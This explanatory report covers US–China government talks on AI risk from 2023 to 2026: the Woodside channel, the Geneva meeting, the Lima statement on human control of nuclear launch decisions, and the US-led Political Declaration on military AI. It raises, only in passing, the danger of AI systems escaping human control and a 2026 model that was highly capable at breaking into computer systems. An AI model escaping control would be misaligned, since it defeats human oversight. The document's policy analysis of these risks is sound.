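# How the Biden administration framed US–China AI talks within its wider AI strategy

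## Where did talks with China fit in Biden's AI strategy?

Between November 2023 and November 2024, the Biden administration kept open a diplomatic channel with China on the risks of artificial intelligence. Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to it when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, and the two governments held one session under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The channel was a small part of a China policy that was mostly competitive. Over the same period, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, sped up the American military's use of AI and signed up other countries to American norms for military AI. Biden's officials saw no contradiction in this, because they expected the competition with China to go on indefinitely and regarded regular talks as a way to keep it from turning into a war.

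### The slogans and the people

The public name for Biden's China policy was "invest, align, compete". In *The Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*, a speech he gave as secretary of state, Antony Blinken (2022) said the United States would invest in its own economy, innovation and democracy, align its efforts with those of its allies and partners, and draw on both to compete with China. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, trace the slogan to an internal strategy that the White House finished in late 2021. The second verb was originally "unite", but officials softened it after experts objected that many countries did not want to pick a side.

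Officials used the idea of managed competition to explain talks with China, which none of the three verbs covers. It held that the two countries should compete hard but stay in regular contact, so that a misunderstanding or an accident does not become a conflict. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had argued for something similar in a 2019 article with Kurt Campbell, later Biden's chief Asia adviser.

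A third phrase, "small yard, high fence", described the government's plan to restrict only a few technologies, but tightly. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), an unnamed senior official said the restrictions covered only the most advanced technologies that pose military challenges. But one former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

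Sullivan ran the policy from the White House. He held a weekly meeting on China strategy with the senior directors of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and he personally led the most important talks with Beijing. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, came from a Georgetown University institute that had developed proposals for chip controls. At the NSC he helped identify the points in the semiconductor supply chain where controls would be effective. Chhabra was one of the main designers of the chip controls, and he also led the American delegation to the AI talks in Geneva with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Chhabra's two roles may only mean that few officials were responsible for AI, but they fit the administration's view that restricting China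 and talking to it were parts of the same job.

### Sullivan's case for doing both

Sullivan made the argument most fully on 30 January 2024, three days after meeting his Chinese counterpart in Bangkok. The Council on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*. He said he had no new strategy to announce and wanted to show how the existing one had worked in practice.

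He started from the premise that decades of American efforts to change China had failed and that it would remain a major power for the foreseeable future. The two countries therefore had to find ways to live alongside each other, in a competition that would not reach "a neat and decisive end state". If the rivalry is permanent, talks can do more than buy time until Washington wins. A habit of talking that prevents even one serious accident is worth having for its own sake, and it has little downside so long as nobody makes concessions to get it.

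On timing, Sullivan argued that investment at home and closer alliances had "created the conditions for more effective diplomacy". When Biden took office, he said, Beijing believed that the United States was in terminal decline. He did not explain why this mattered, but presumably a government that thinks its rival is collapsing sees little reason to deal with it. Officials had already made the same case to reporters before the Woodside summit. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), one listed the new industrial laws and the strengthened alliances, then said that now was "precisely the time for high-level diplomacy".

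The actual order of events was messier. Blinken offered Beijing more direct communication in May 2022. China froze military, climate and counternarcotics contacts later that year, after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, Blinken called off a trip to Beijing because a Chinese surveillance balloon was drifting across the United States. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the push for a high-level channel came partly from allies, who warned privately after the Pelosi visit that the two powers were on a collision course over Taiwan. They also think China's weakening economy made Beijing more willing to deal. American strength may well have helped, but the administration had been trying to talk for some time before Beijing agreed.

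Finally, Sullivan said that the talks were meant to correct misperceptions and avoid surprises, and that the United States gave up no competitive measures to get them. While cabinet secretaries travelled to Beijing in 2023, the administration went ahead with limits on investment in China and updated its export controls. American officials used the meetings to explain those measures and to insist that they were not an attack on China's prosperity.

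Stephen Hadley, who had held Sullivan's job under George W. Bush and chaired the event, pressed him on whether Washington should admit that its security measures would hurt the Chinese economy. Sullivan did not answer directly. He replied that the administration had told Beijing in advance what it would do and why, and that China had long harmed American businesses in the name of security. The same evening, he announced that AI talks would start in the spring and that restrictions on AI hardware would keep growing, since the chip controls would need further updates as the technology advanced.

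Sullivan also wanted to limit the talks to a few working-level subjects where the administration saw a chance of results. He said it would not rebuild the broad dialogues of earlier decades and was "definitely not interested in dialogue just for dialogue's sake". He included the risks of AI among the subjects on which it was ready to coordinate.

Sullivan explained why the AI talks would cover little besides risk when an audience member, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked about a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe was negotiating. Sullivan said the United States and China had very different visions of how to govern AI, so the dialogue with Beijing would concentrate on their responsibility, as two major AI powers, to manage the risks. The United States would pursue its wider vision, built on fundamental rights, through its own rules and international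 institutions.

The administration's argument is thin on what would count as a result. Before the Woodside summit, officials told reporters not to expect a long list of outcomes, because the goals were to manage competition and keep channels open. Sarah Beran, the NSC's senior director for China, later told Chivvis and Hsia that a list of deliverables was "the wrong metric" for US–China meetings. That is a reasonable view of diplomacy with a rival, but it is hard to reconcile with a refusal to talk for the sake of talking, since an outsider has no obvious way to tell a meeting that reduced misperception from one that merely took place.

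### How the AI channel came about

Much of the inside account comes from Chivvis and Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials and checked their accounts against public statements and press reports. Their study rests largely on what those officials remember and how they see their own work. Chivvis and Hsia warn of possible "self-aggrandizements", and they had no access to internal Chinese records. They thank Sullivan and Chhabra, among others, in the edition published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The study is good evidence of what the White House thought it was doing, but much weaker evidence of how Beijing interpreted it. Its section on AI safety is one paragraph long, which is a fair indication of how small a part the subject played in the policy as a whole.

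A private channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, led to the Woodside meeting. Biden and Xi had agreed to the channel in principle at a summit in Bali in November 2022, but the balloon incident delayed it, and the two men first met in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. One participant described the routine as flying in, driving to the hotel and sitting in a room for hours. A former official said the Vienna conversations lasted more than fifteen hours. The meetings usually had separate sessions on bilateral questions, world affairs and Taiwan, and Sullivan sometimes brought only one or two aides to the Taiwan session.

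Sullivan and Wang spent much of their time in Vienna discussing the word "competition". Chinese leaders understood it to mean that one side wins and the other loses, and Wang would not accept it as a description of the relationship. Sullivan told him that Americans admire competition and see it as the basis of their politics and economy. Wang did not adopt the term, but the Vienna talks opened the way for visits to Beijing by Blinken in June, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in July and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in August.

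Sullivan and Wang prepared the summit in Malta in September and in Washington in late October. AI seems to have been added to the agenda late. When Sullivan described the Malta meeting in his January speech, he mentioned counternarcotics and military communication as subjects for the summit, but not AI. Six days before the Woodside summit, a reporter asked whether fentanyl, AI and detained Americans would come up, and a senior official said only that all three were possible.

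After the summit, Biden presented AI as the last of three results, following renewed cooperation against the fentanyl trade and the return of direct contact between the two militaries. He said experts from both countries would meet to discuss "risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence", and immediately added that the United States would continue to compete vigorously (Biden, 2023, *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California*). China had suspended earlier counternarcotics and military contacts. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* noted at the time that AI was the new item, and Biden gave no details about it.

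Each government then published its own summary of the meeting, and the two summaries suggest that the governments expected the AI talks to cover different things. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says both leaders saw a need for government talks to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and make it safer. It also reports Biden telling Xi that the United States will keep stopping others from using advanced American technology against its security. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) confirms the agreement on "government talks on AI" but doesn't mention risk or safety. In it, Xi lists AI among the fields for mutually beneficial cooperation, complains that export controls and investment screening seriously hurt China's interests, and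 says competition between major powers cannot solve problems.

Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok for about twelve hours on 26 and 27 January 2024 and discussed next steps towards an AI dialogue in the spring, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting*. Sullivan told Hadley a few days later that agreeing to launch the dialogue was the first of the main results. Chivvis and Hsia describe the meeting in one place as focused on Taiwan and North Korea and in another as groundwork for the AI talks. Both descriptions are probably right, since a date for a first meeting is far easier to agree on than anything about Taiwan. The official who briefed reporters on Bangkok added that such channels did "not indicate a change in approach on the PRC".

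NY1 (2024) reported that Biden and Xi discussed AI again by telephone on 2 April 2024. The Geneva session followed six weeks later. At their last meeting, in Lima that November, Biden again told Xi that investment at home and alignment with allies were central to his foreign policy, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

### The talks and the other measures, by date

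The administration continued its other AI policies while pursuing the talks. It tightened the chip controls four weeks before the Woodside summit. Three weeks before the Lima summit, it issued the National Security Memorandum on AI, which directed the government's use of AI for defence and intelligence. Xi still attended both summits. The United States also drafted the Political Declaration, a set of non-binding norms for military AI. China had not endorsed it by the time of Woodside, though 45 other countries had.

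| Date | Talks with China | Declaration, Memorandum and controls |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Blinken postpones his trip to Beijing over the balloon | The United States issues the Political Declaration in The Hague |
| 10–11 May 2023 | Sullivan and Wang meet in Vienna | |
| 9 August 2023 | | Biden orders limits on US investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI |
| 17–19 September 2023 | Sullivan and Wang meet in Malta | |
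| 17 October 2023 | | The Commerce Department tightens the chip controls of October 2022 |
| 27 October 2023 | Wang meets Biden and Sullivan in Washington | |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to open the AI channel (15 November) | The United States opens a revised Declaration to endorsement |
| 26–27 January 2024 | Sullivan and Wang plan the AI talks in Bangkok | |
| 2 April 2024 | Biden and Xi discuss AI by telephone | |
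| May 2024 | The AI channel meets in Geneva | |
| 27–29 August 2024 | Sullivan visits Beijing and meets Xi | |
| 24 October 2024 | | Biden issues the Memorandum |
| 28 October 2024 | | The Treasury completes the investment rules |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |

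## What were the AI talks for, and what did they produce?

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 produced very little, and American officials had not promised more. The administration's one substantive agreement with China on AI came six months later in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan has since said that the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. If so, work on it began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, well before the Geneva meeting.

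### What officials said beforehand

When Blinken visited Beijing in April 2024, he and Wang agreed to hold the talks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters article *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The White House said the purpose was to exchange views on how the two governments understand and try to address the risks of advanced AI systems.

Senior officials briefed reporters anonymously on a press call the Friday before the meeting. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks*, one of them said the meeting would cover only risk and safety, chiefly in the most advanced AI, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables". Each side would explain what it saw as the technical risks and raise its concerns directly.

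The officials ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier systems, and said that American "technology protection policies", which include the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation". The administration was still tightening those controls, so it presumably did not want anyone in Beijing or Congress to think it might trade them away.

According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, one official also compared the meeting to Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war, and said that communication on critical AI risks "can make the world safer". But in the same briefings, an official told reporters that the two countries were competing to write the rules for AI, although some rules might suit everyone. The American delegation also planned to complain about China's use of AI in its military and security services.

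When reporters asked whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, the officials would not predict an outcome. One told Reuters that they expected to discuss "the full range of risks" and would not prejudge the details.

### Two accounts of the meeting

The delegations met behind closed doors, and each government published its own summary the next day. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". It did not specify the misuse. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America described the exchange as deep, professional and constructive, but said that China had taken "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated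 Press report, compared the two summaries and found one point of substance in common: the Chinese side also reported that both governments recognised that AI carries risks as well as opportunities. The American summary lists no shared concerns and gives no date for a second meeting.

Some later analysts blame the choice of delegates. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026), in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the same point and adds that the two sides had expected different conversations. The White House's list of Chinese participants complicates this a little, because besides diplomats, China sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and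 its state planning agency. Still, a diplomat responsible for North America led the group, and officials from a technology ministry are not necessarily technical experts.

Two years later, four people who had attended the meeting described it to the Los Angeles Times. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese side dismissed as academic the danger that AI systems could escape human control, and soon turned to export controls. The high hopes seem inconsistent with the briefing before the meeting. Officials may have kept public expectations low in case the talks failed, or the attendees may now describe more disappointment than they felt at the time.

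Chhabra's comments at the time, in June 2024, give some support to the rest of this account. He said that American officials sometimes heard from China that "the West can afford to be worried about risk and safety", while China would concentrate on putting AI to use. He was describing Chinese attitudes generally and declined to discuss private diplomatic exchanges.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled as the United States is". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and many American companies are trying to build one. In Sullivan's view, Chinese officials found talk of losing control of such a system abstract and largely irrelevant to how AI was spreading through their own economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts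 that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks, and says it has fallen behind because it is short of computing power. If Remler is right, some of the indifference in Geneva may have been a bargaining position. There is little public evidence from the Chinese side to show which former official's interpretation is correct.

### Was it dialogue for its own sake?

Sullivan said in January 2024 that he had no interest in dialogue for its own sake. Five months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), the journalist Ellen Nakashima asked Chhabra whether the Geneva talks had been just that, what progress he had made, and whether either side had sought concessions.

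Chhabra did not point to any progress. He said that as AI systems grow more powerful, the two governments "should simply have a venue to talk about risks and safety". Before they could do much else, they had to find out whether they had similar views of where the technology was going, and the talks would also give them an open channel if they ever needed one. When an audience member asked where the two countries might cooperate, he called Geneva "an opening bid". He said unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts had shown little overlap on what the main risks were, so even a rough agreement about that would be progress.

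That answer gives two ways to judge the talks. The first is whether the governments came closer to agreeing on the risks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an essay written after he left office, Sullivan (2026) says that the Geneva talks produced no significant results but that both sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work". He does not name those areas, and neither government's 2024 summary helps to identify them.

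The record is worse on the second measure, whether the channel stayed open. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, he listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects of his meetings, according to the White House transcript. No second round took place while Biden was in office. Governments can keep a channel ready for an emergency without using it often, but a single meeting does little to build one.

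The administration had good reason to try talks. It learned early that Chinese officials did not share its main worry, which it needed to know before proposing anything more ambitious. But Sullivan had justified selective talks by the prospect of results, and by his own later description, the Geneva meeting did not meet that standard. Ruling out deliverables in advance kept the meeting from looking like a failure, but it also made it very hard for officials to show that the meeting had succeeded.

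### How the nuclear statement came about

Discussion of nuclear weapons proceeded separately and mostly out of public view. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that by May 2024, the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match American declarations that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

In June, Chhabra said the United States had long held that autonomous systems should not come near "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that its allies widely agreed. When Nakashima asked whether China did too, Chhabra said twice that this was "not agreed by China to date".

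The Washington Times (2024) reported this as a Chinese rejection delivered in Geneva. The transcript doesn't fully support that. Chhabra did not say when or where China had responded, and he treated the nuclear issue and the Geneva meeting as separate parts of the question. China may have refused outright or simply not answered.

Kurt Campbell, by then deputy secretary of state, sounded more hopeful at the same event. The Washington Times quotes him as saying that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal, but might talk about other nuclear issues. He gave AI as an example, because both countries understood "on some level" the problems it could cause for military command and control. AI had an advantage as a subject for nuclear diplomacy because China could accept a principle about who decides to use nuclear weapons without limiting how many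 it built.

In Beijing that August, Sullivan held fourteen hours of meetings, including separate meetings with Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. The meeting with Zhang was the first such meeting between an American official and a vice chairman in eight years. Sullivan told reporters about the plan for another round of AI talks but did not mention a nuclear pledge. In September, China declined to endorse a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul, which gave outsiders little reason to expect a change.

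On 16 November, a reporter in Lima brought up Seoul and asked Sullivan how China's position had changed. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing. When pressed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

Sullivan's later essay helps explain why the agreement took so long. He writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. He told the Los Angeles Times that China tends to see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". These points explain Chinese reluctance, but Sullivan has offered no real answer as to why Xi accepted the wording in November after his government had held out in June.

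### What the Lima statement covers

The White House readout says that Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. The readout also says the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The statement does not define human control. Suppose software detects what looks like an incoming attack, recommends a response and gives a president four minutes to approve it. This procedure is compatible with the statement because a human still makes the decision, although the president might have no practical way to question the recommendation.

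The commitment also does not cover the AI that militaries can use before a launch decision to interpret warnings, choose targets and advise commanders. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI could process sensor data fast enough to track mobile land-based missiles and submarines. Countries count on these weapons surviving a first strike, and a government that fears losing them has a reason to launch early, even if a human makes every launch decision.

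News reports have sometimes made the agreement sound broader than it was. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a deal to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, a term that usually includes warning and communication systems. The leaders' sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons.

There are no arrangements for verification either. In his essay, Sullivan explains why verification is difficult for AI in general. Missiles and warheads have detectable signatures and can be counted, but it is much harder to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model may also serve both scientific research and weapons. To check AI's role in nuclear launch decisions, an inspector would need to see how a government plans to order a launch, and it is hard to imagine either country allowing that.

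### Empty promise or precedent?

Sullivan's own remarks support much of the case that the statement was empty. Asked in Lima how urgent the threat was, he said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI: "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." The United States was already committed to human control. If China had no plans to give up human control either, the two leaders had promised only to continue what they were already doing, with no way to check on each other.

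He defended the agreement by saying that "you need to start somewhere" and build on basic principles. He thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field. He described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculations, and distinguished it from arms control, which deals with how many weapons countries have and where they put them. He hoped for further steps but did not predict any.

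Sullivan, who has an obvious interest in the description, later called Lima "a breaking of the seal". The description has some basis, since China accepted in November a principle it had not accepted in June, despite Russian opposition to similar language elsewhere. Others have since treated the agreement as a model. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that people in the AI business were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, like the nuclear one, instead of one sweeping agreement.

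The evidence supports a modest version of the second reading. The statement probably placed no new restraint on nuclear forces, but it had some value as a diplomatic precedent if a later government used it. Biden had two months left in office. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

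### The channel after Biden

Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team that "they should really pick up that dialogue", but found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. The talks lapsed, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

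Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic unveiled in spring 2026, did more to revive the channel than anything agreed in Geneva or Lima. The model was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Sullivan thought China's sense of urgency had risen since his time in office, when it had been "considerably lower than ours". Singer also argued that 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024, though he wanted Washington to keep refusing to trade chips for safety commitments.

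The first session under Trump was in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier Geneva talks, and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the announcement from China's state news agency, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua,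 2026), used "AI".

The revived channel is more ambitious than Biden's in some respects. Its subject includes the benefits of AI, and the incident channel gives it a practical use between meetings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reasons were similar to Sullivan's. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to show that two countries could compete while meeting their responsibilities.

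Bessent also said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where they were to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That goes well beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the two governments covered in Lima, but exchanging practices commits neither side to anything.

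## How did the US build a coalition on military AI, and where did that leave China?

By May 2024, 54 other states had joined the United States in endorsing the Political Declaration, a set of norms for military AI. China had not endorsed it, and the US talks with China had yet to produce anything. American officials said any country could join, but they had launched the Declaration partly to show how American policy differed from China's, and their public statements show no particular effort to persuade China to join.

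### Where the Declaration came from

Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, announced the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Declaration is not legally binding, and its contents came largely from the Pentagon. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the Declaration's approach to ethical principles that the Defense Department adopted in 2020 and to later policies such as Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons. The approach, which Jenkins called "responsible speed", assumes that militaries will use AI and tries to make them careful about it.

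Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration covers not only weapons but also software for payroll, promotions, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the Declaration. Until then, diplomats at the United Nations had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons. Kahn (2024) argues in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that this left most military uses of AI without international guidelines.

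### The measures, applied to a drone

The revised version of November 2023 has ten measures, which Vergun (2023) lists in full in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. To illustrate them, suppose an army wants a drone that circles over a desert, finds enemy air-defence radars and dives into them without asking an operator first.

The army would first define the drone's job, specifying the radars, the terrain and the duration. Senior officials would then oversee the project, because an error could kill people. The Declaration leaves the form of that oversight to each state. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the directive's revision, called these reviews "a huge bureaucratic lift", since several undersecretaries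 and the vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024).

Lawyers would check that the army could use the drone within the laws of war, for instance that it could tell a military radar from a civilian one. Engineers would test it against decoys and jamming and keep records that the army's own staff could audit. If the software kept learning after delivery, they would also have to monitor whether its safety features still worked. Operators would learn where the drone fails, to avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. The drone would also need a safeguard, such as a way to switch it off if it began to follow the wrong vehicle.

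Suppose the army then moves the drone to a city without changing anything. Under the Declaration, it should define the new use and test for it. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who worked under Jenkins, described this kind of case in general terms in Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), calling it risky because the system would be working in surroundings it was not designed for.

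However, the measures do not set a standard for how reliable the drone must be, forbid it from attacking without a human's approval, or give other countries a right to see the test results. Steene and Jenks say that only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit a system, and endorsing states promise the public only "appropriate information" about what they have done.

### What changed between February and November

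*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) points out that no other state publicly endorsed the February version. The United States then negotiated the wording with possible partners, and the twelve original principles became ten. The new text added the warning about automation bias and asked states to consider using AI to protect civilians. Depp says it also dropped a promise to keep discussing implementation, but AGORA's copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) still includes that promise in a list of commitments at the end.

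Two provisions on human control in the February text are missing from the November text. One asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* reported. The other asked states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

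Depp's explanation is that many of the states that signed did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. This is an analyst's account, not an official one, but it is plausible because Austria and Ireland, both early endorsers, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

Washington had already made the commitment jointly with Britain and France, and kept pressing China and Russia to follow. The February clause was broader than the Lima statement because the word "informing" would cover warning software as well as the launch decision. The document that China declined to endorse in Seoul in September 2024 was similarly broad, calling for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). The Lima statement's narrower wording may be one reason Xi could agree to it.

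### Who endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of countries to endorse the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) in London on 1 November 2023. Kahn counts 31 countries in that group, and Steene and Jenks count 32. On 13 November, two days before the Woodside summit, the declaration listed 45 states besides the United States. The total was 47 within days and 51 by early January. It had reached 55 by 15 May 2024, according to Jenkins's Senate testimony, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2024).

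More than half of the endorsers were European, but the list also included Singapore, Morocco, Malawi and Libya. American officials had wanted this breadth from the start so that the Declaration would not look like a NATO project. Fox News noted in March 2024 that several large or active military powers had not endorsed it, including China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil.

That month, officials from 60 countries met near Washington to plan how to apply the text. Fourteen of the countries had not endorsed it and attended as observers. The officials set up three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain took charge of testing and technical safeguards, Canada and Portugal of training and accountability, and Austria of legal review and senior oversight.

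### Did Washington invite Beijing?

The US invited China to join in general terms. "We invite all states to join us," Jenkins said in The Hague, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). Paul Dean, another senior arms control official, said in May 2024 that the group did not include China but was open to any country "ready and willing" to contribute, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). Horowitz also acknowledged China's absence and said that the separate dialogue agreed at Woodside would be helpful, whatever its outcome.

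Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023) reported that the pact's launch was meant to draw a contrast with what a senior defence official called "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China". To join, China would have had to endorse a text that it had not helped to write and that American officials had introduced by criticising China.

Stewart could have raised the subject when she met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, on 6 November 2023, a week before the State Department published its list. Her account of the meeting in Arms Control Today covers nuclear policy and ways to reduce risk but does not mention the Declaration. Jenkins told the Senate that China later declined a second meeting and gave no substantive response to the American suggestions. A direct invitation might therefore have achieved nothing. In Wang's *US-led AI declaration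 on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, analysts said China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options.

### The agreements that China did join

China endorsed several other texts on AI in the same period, most of them about civilian uses. It joined the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which, as Kahn notes, left out military uses. The civilian summits continued in Seoul in May 2024. At the United Nations, China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. A senior American official told reporters that leaving military AI out of the American resolution was "a purposeful choice" to get consensus. The G7, which does not include China, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

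| Text | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI, in general terms | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Military AI, ten measures | Drafted | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety of civilian AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Safe AI for development | Led | Co-sponsored |
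| UN resolution, July 2024 | Help for countries with less AI capacity | Co-sponsored | Led |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI, including nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

China endorsed the February 2023 call to action on military AI, which Lee describes as modest in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Seoul blueprint went further, covering risk assessments, human control and nuclear weapons. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that about 60 countries endorsed it and about 30 others that had sent officials, including China, did not. China seems to have been much more willing to endorse general aims for military AI than detailed practices.

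### Starting with the willing

Jenkins told the Senate that the administration was following an approach it had already used in space. In 2022 Harris promised that the United States would not carry out missile tests that destroy satellites. Another 37 countries then made the same promise, and 155 supported a UN resolution backing it. Jenkins also said that norms and other risk-reduction tools gave Washington a basis for criticising China's refusal to discuss nuclear risks.

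The comparison with space is weak on verification, however. Stewart said that a ban on anti-satellite missile tests is largely verifiable, because other countries can see the missile go up and the debris it leaves in orbit. They can't observe how a rival tested its targeting software in the same way.

In a 2023 paper for the Aspen Institute, Jenkins gave the best argument for a non-binding text. Governments that agree on rules too early may commit themselves to an approach that the technology soon makes obsolete, but if they wait too long, they lose the chance to influence how militaries use it. Because the Declaration is non-binding, endorsing states can revise it whenever they like. Common standards should also make it easier for allies to fight together, whether or not China adopts them. Depp warned that countries that consider autonomous systems unsafe may object to operating alongside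 them, so he wanted Washington to recruit Norway and the Philippines.

Kahn makes the more ambitious claim that the Declaration can work like the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced the danger that one side would misread the other. But two of those measures, the Moscow hotline and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, were arrangements with the Soviet Union, whereas most of the Declaration's endorsers are countries the United States does not expect to fight. Better testing by those countries may still prevent accidents, but Washington learns nothing about Chinese systems from it.

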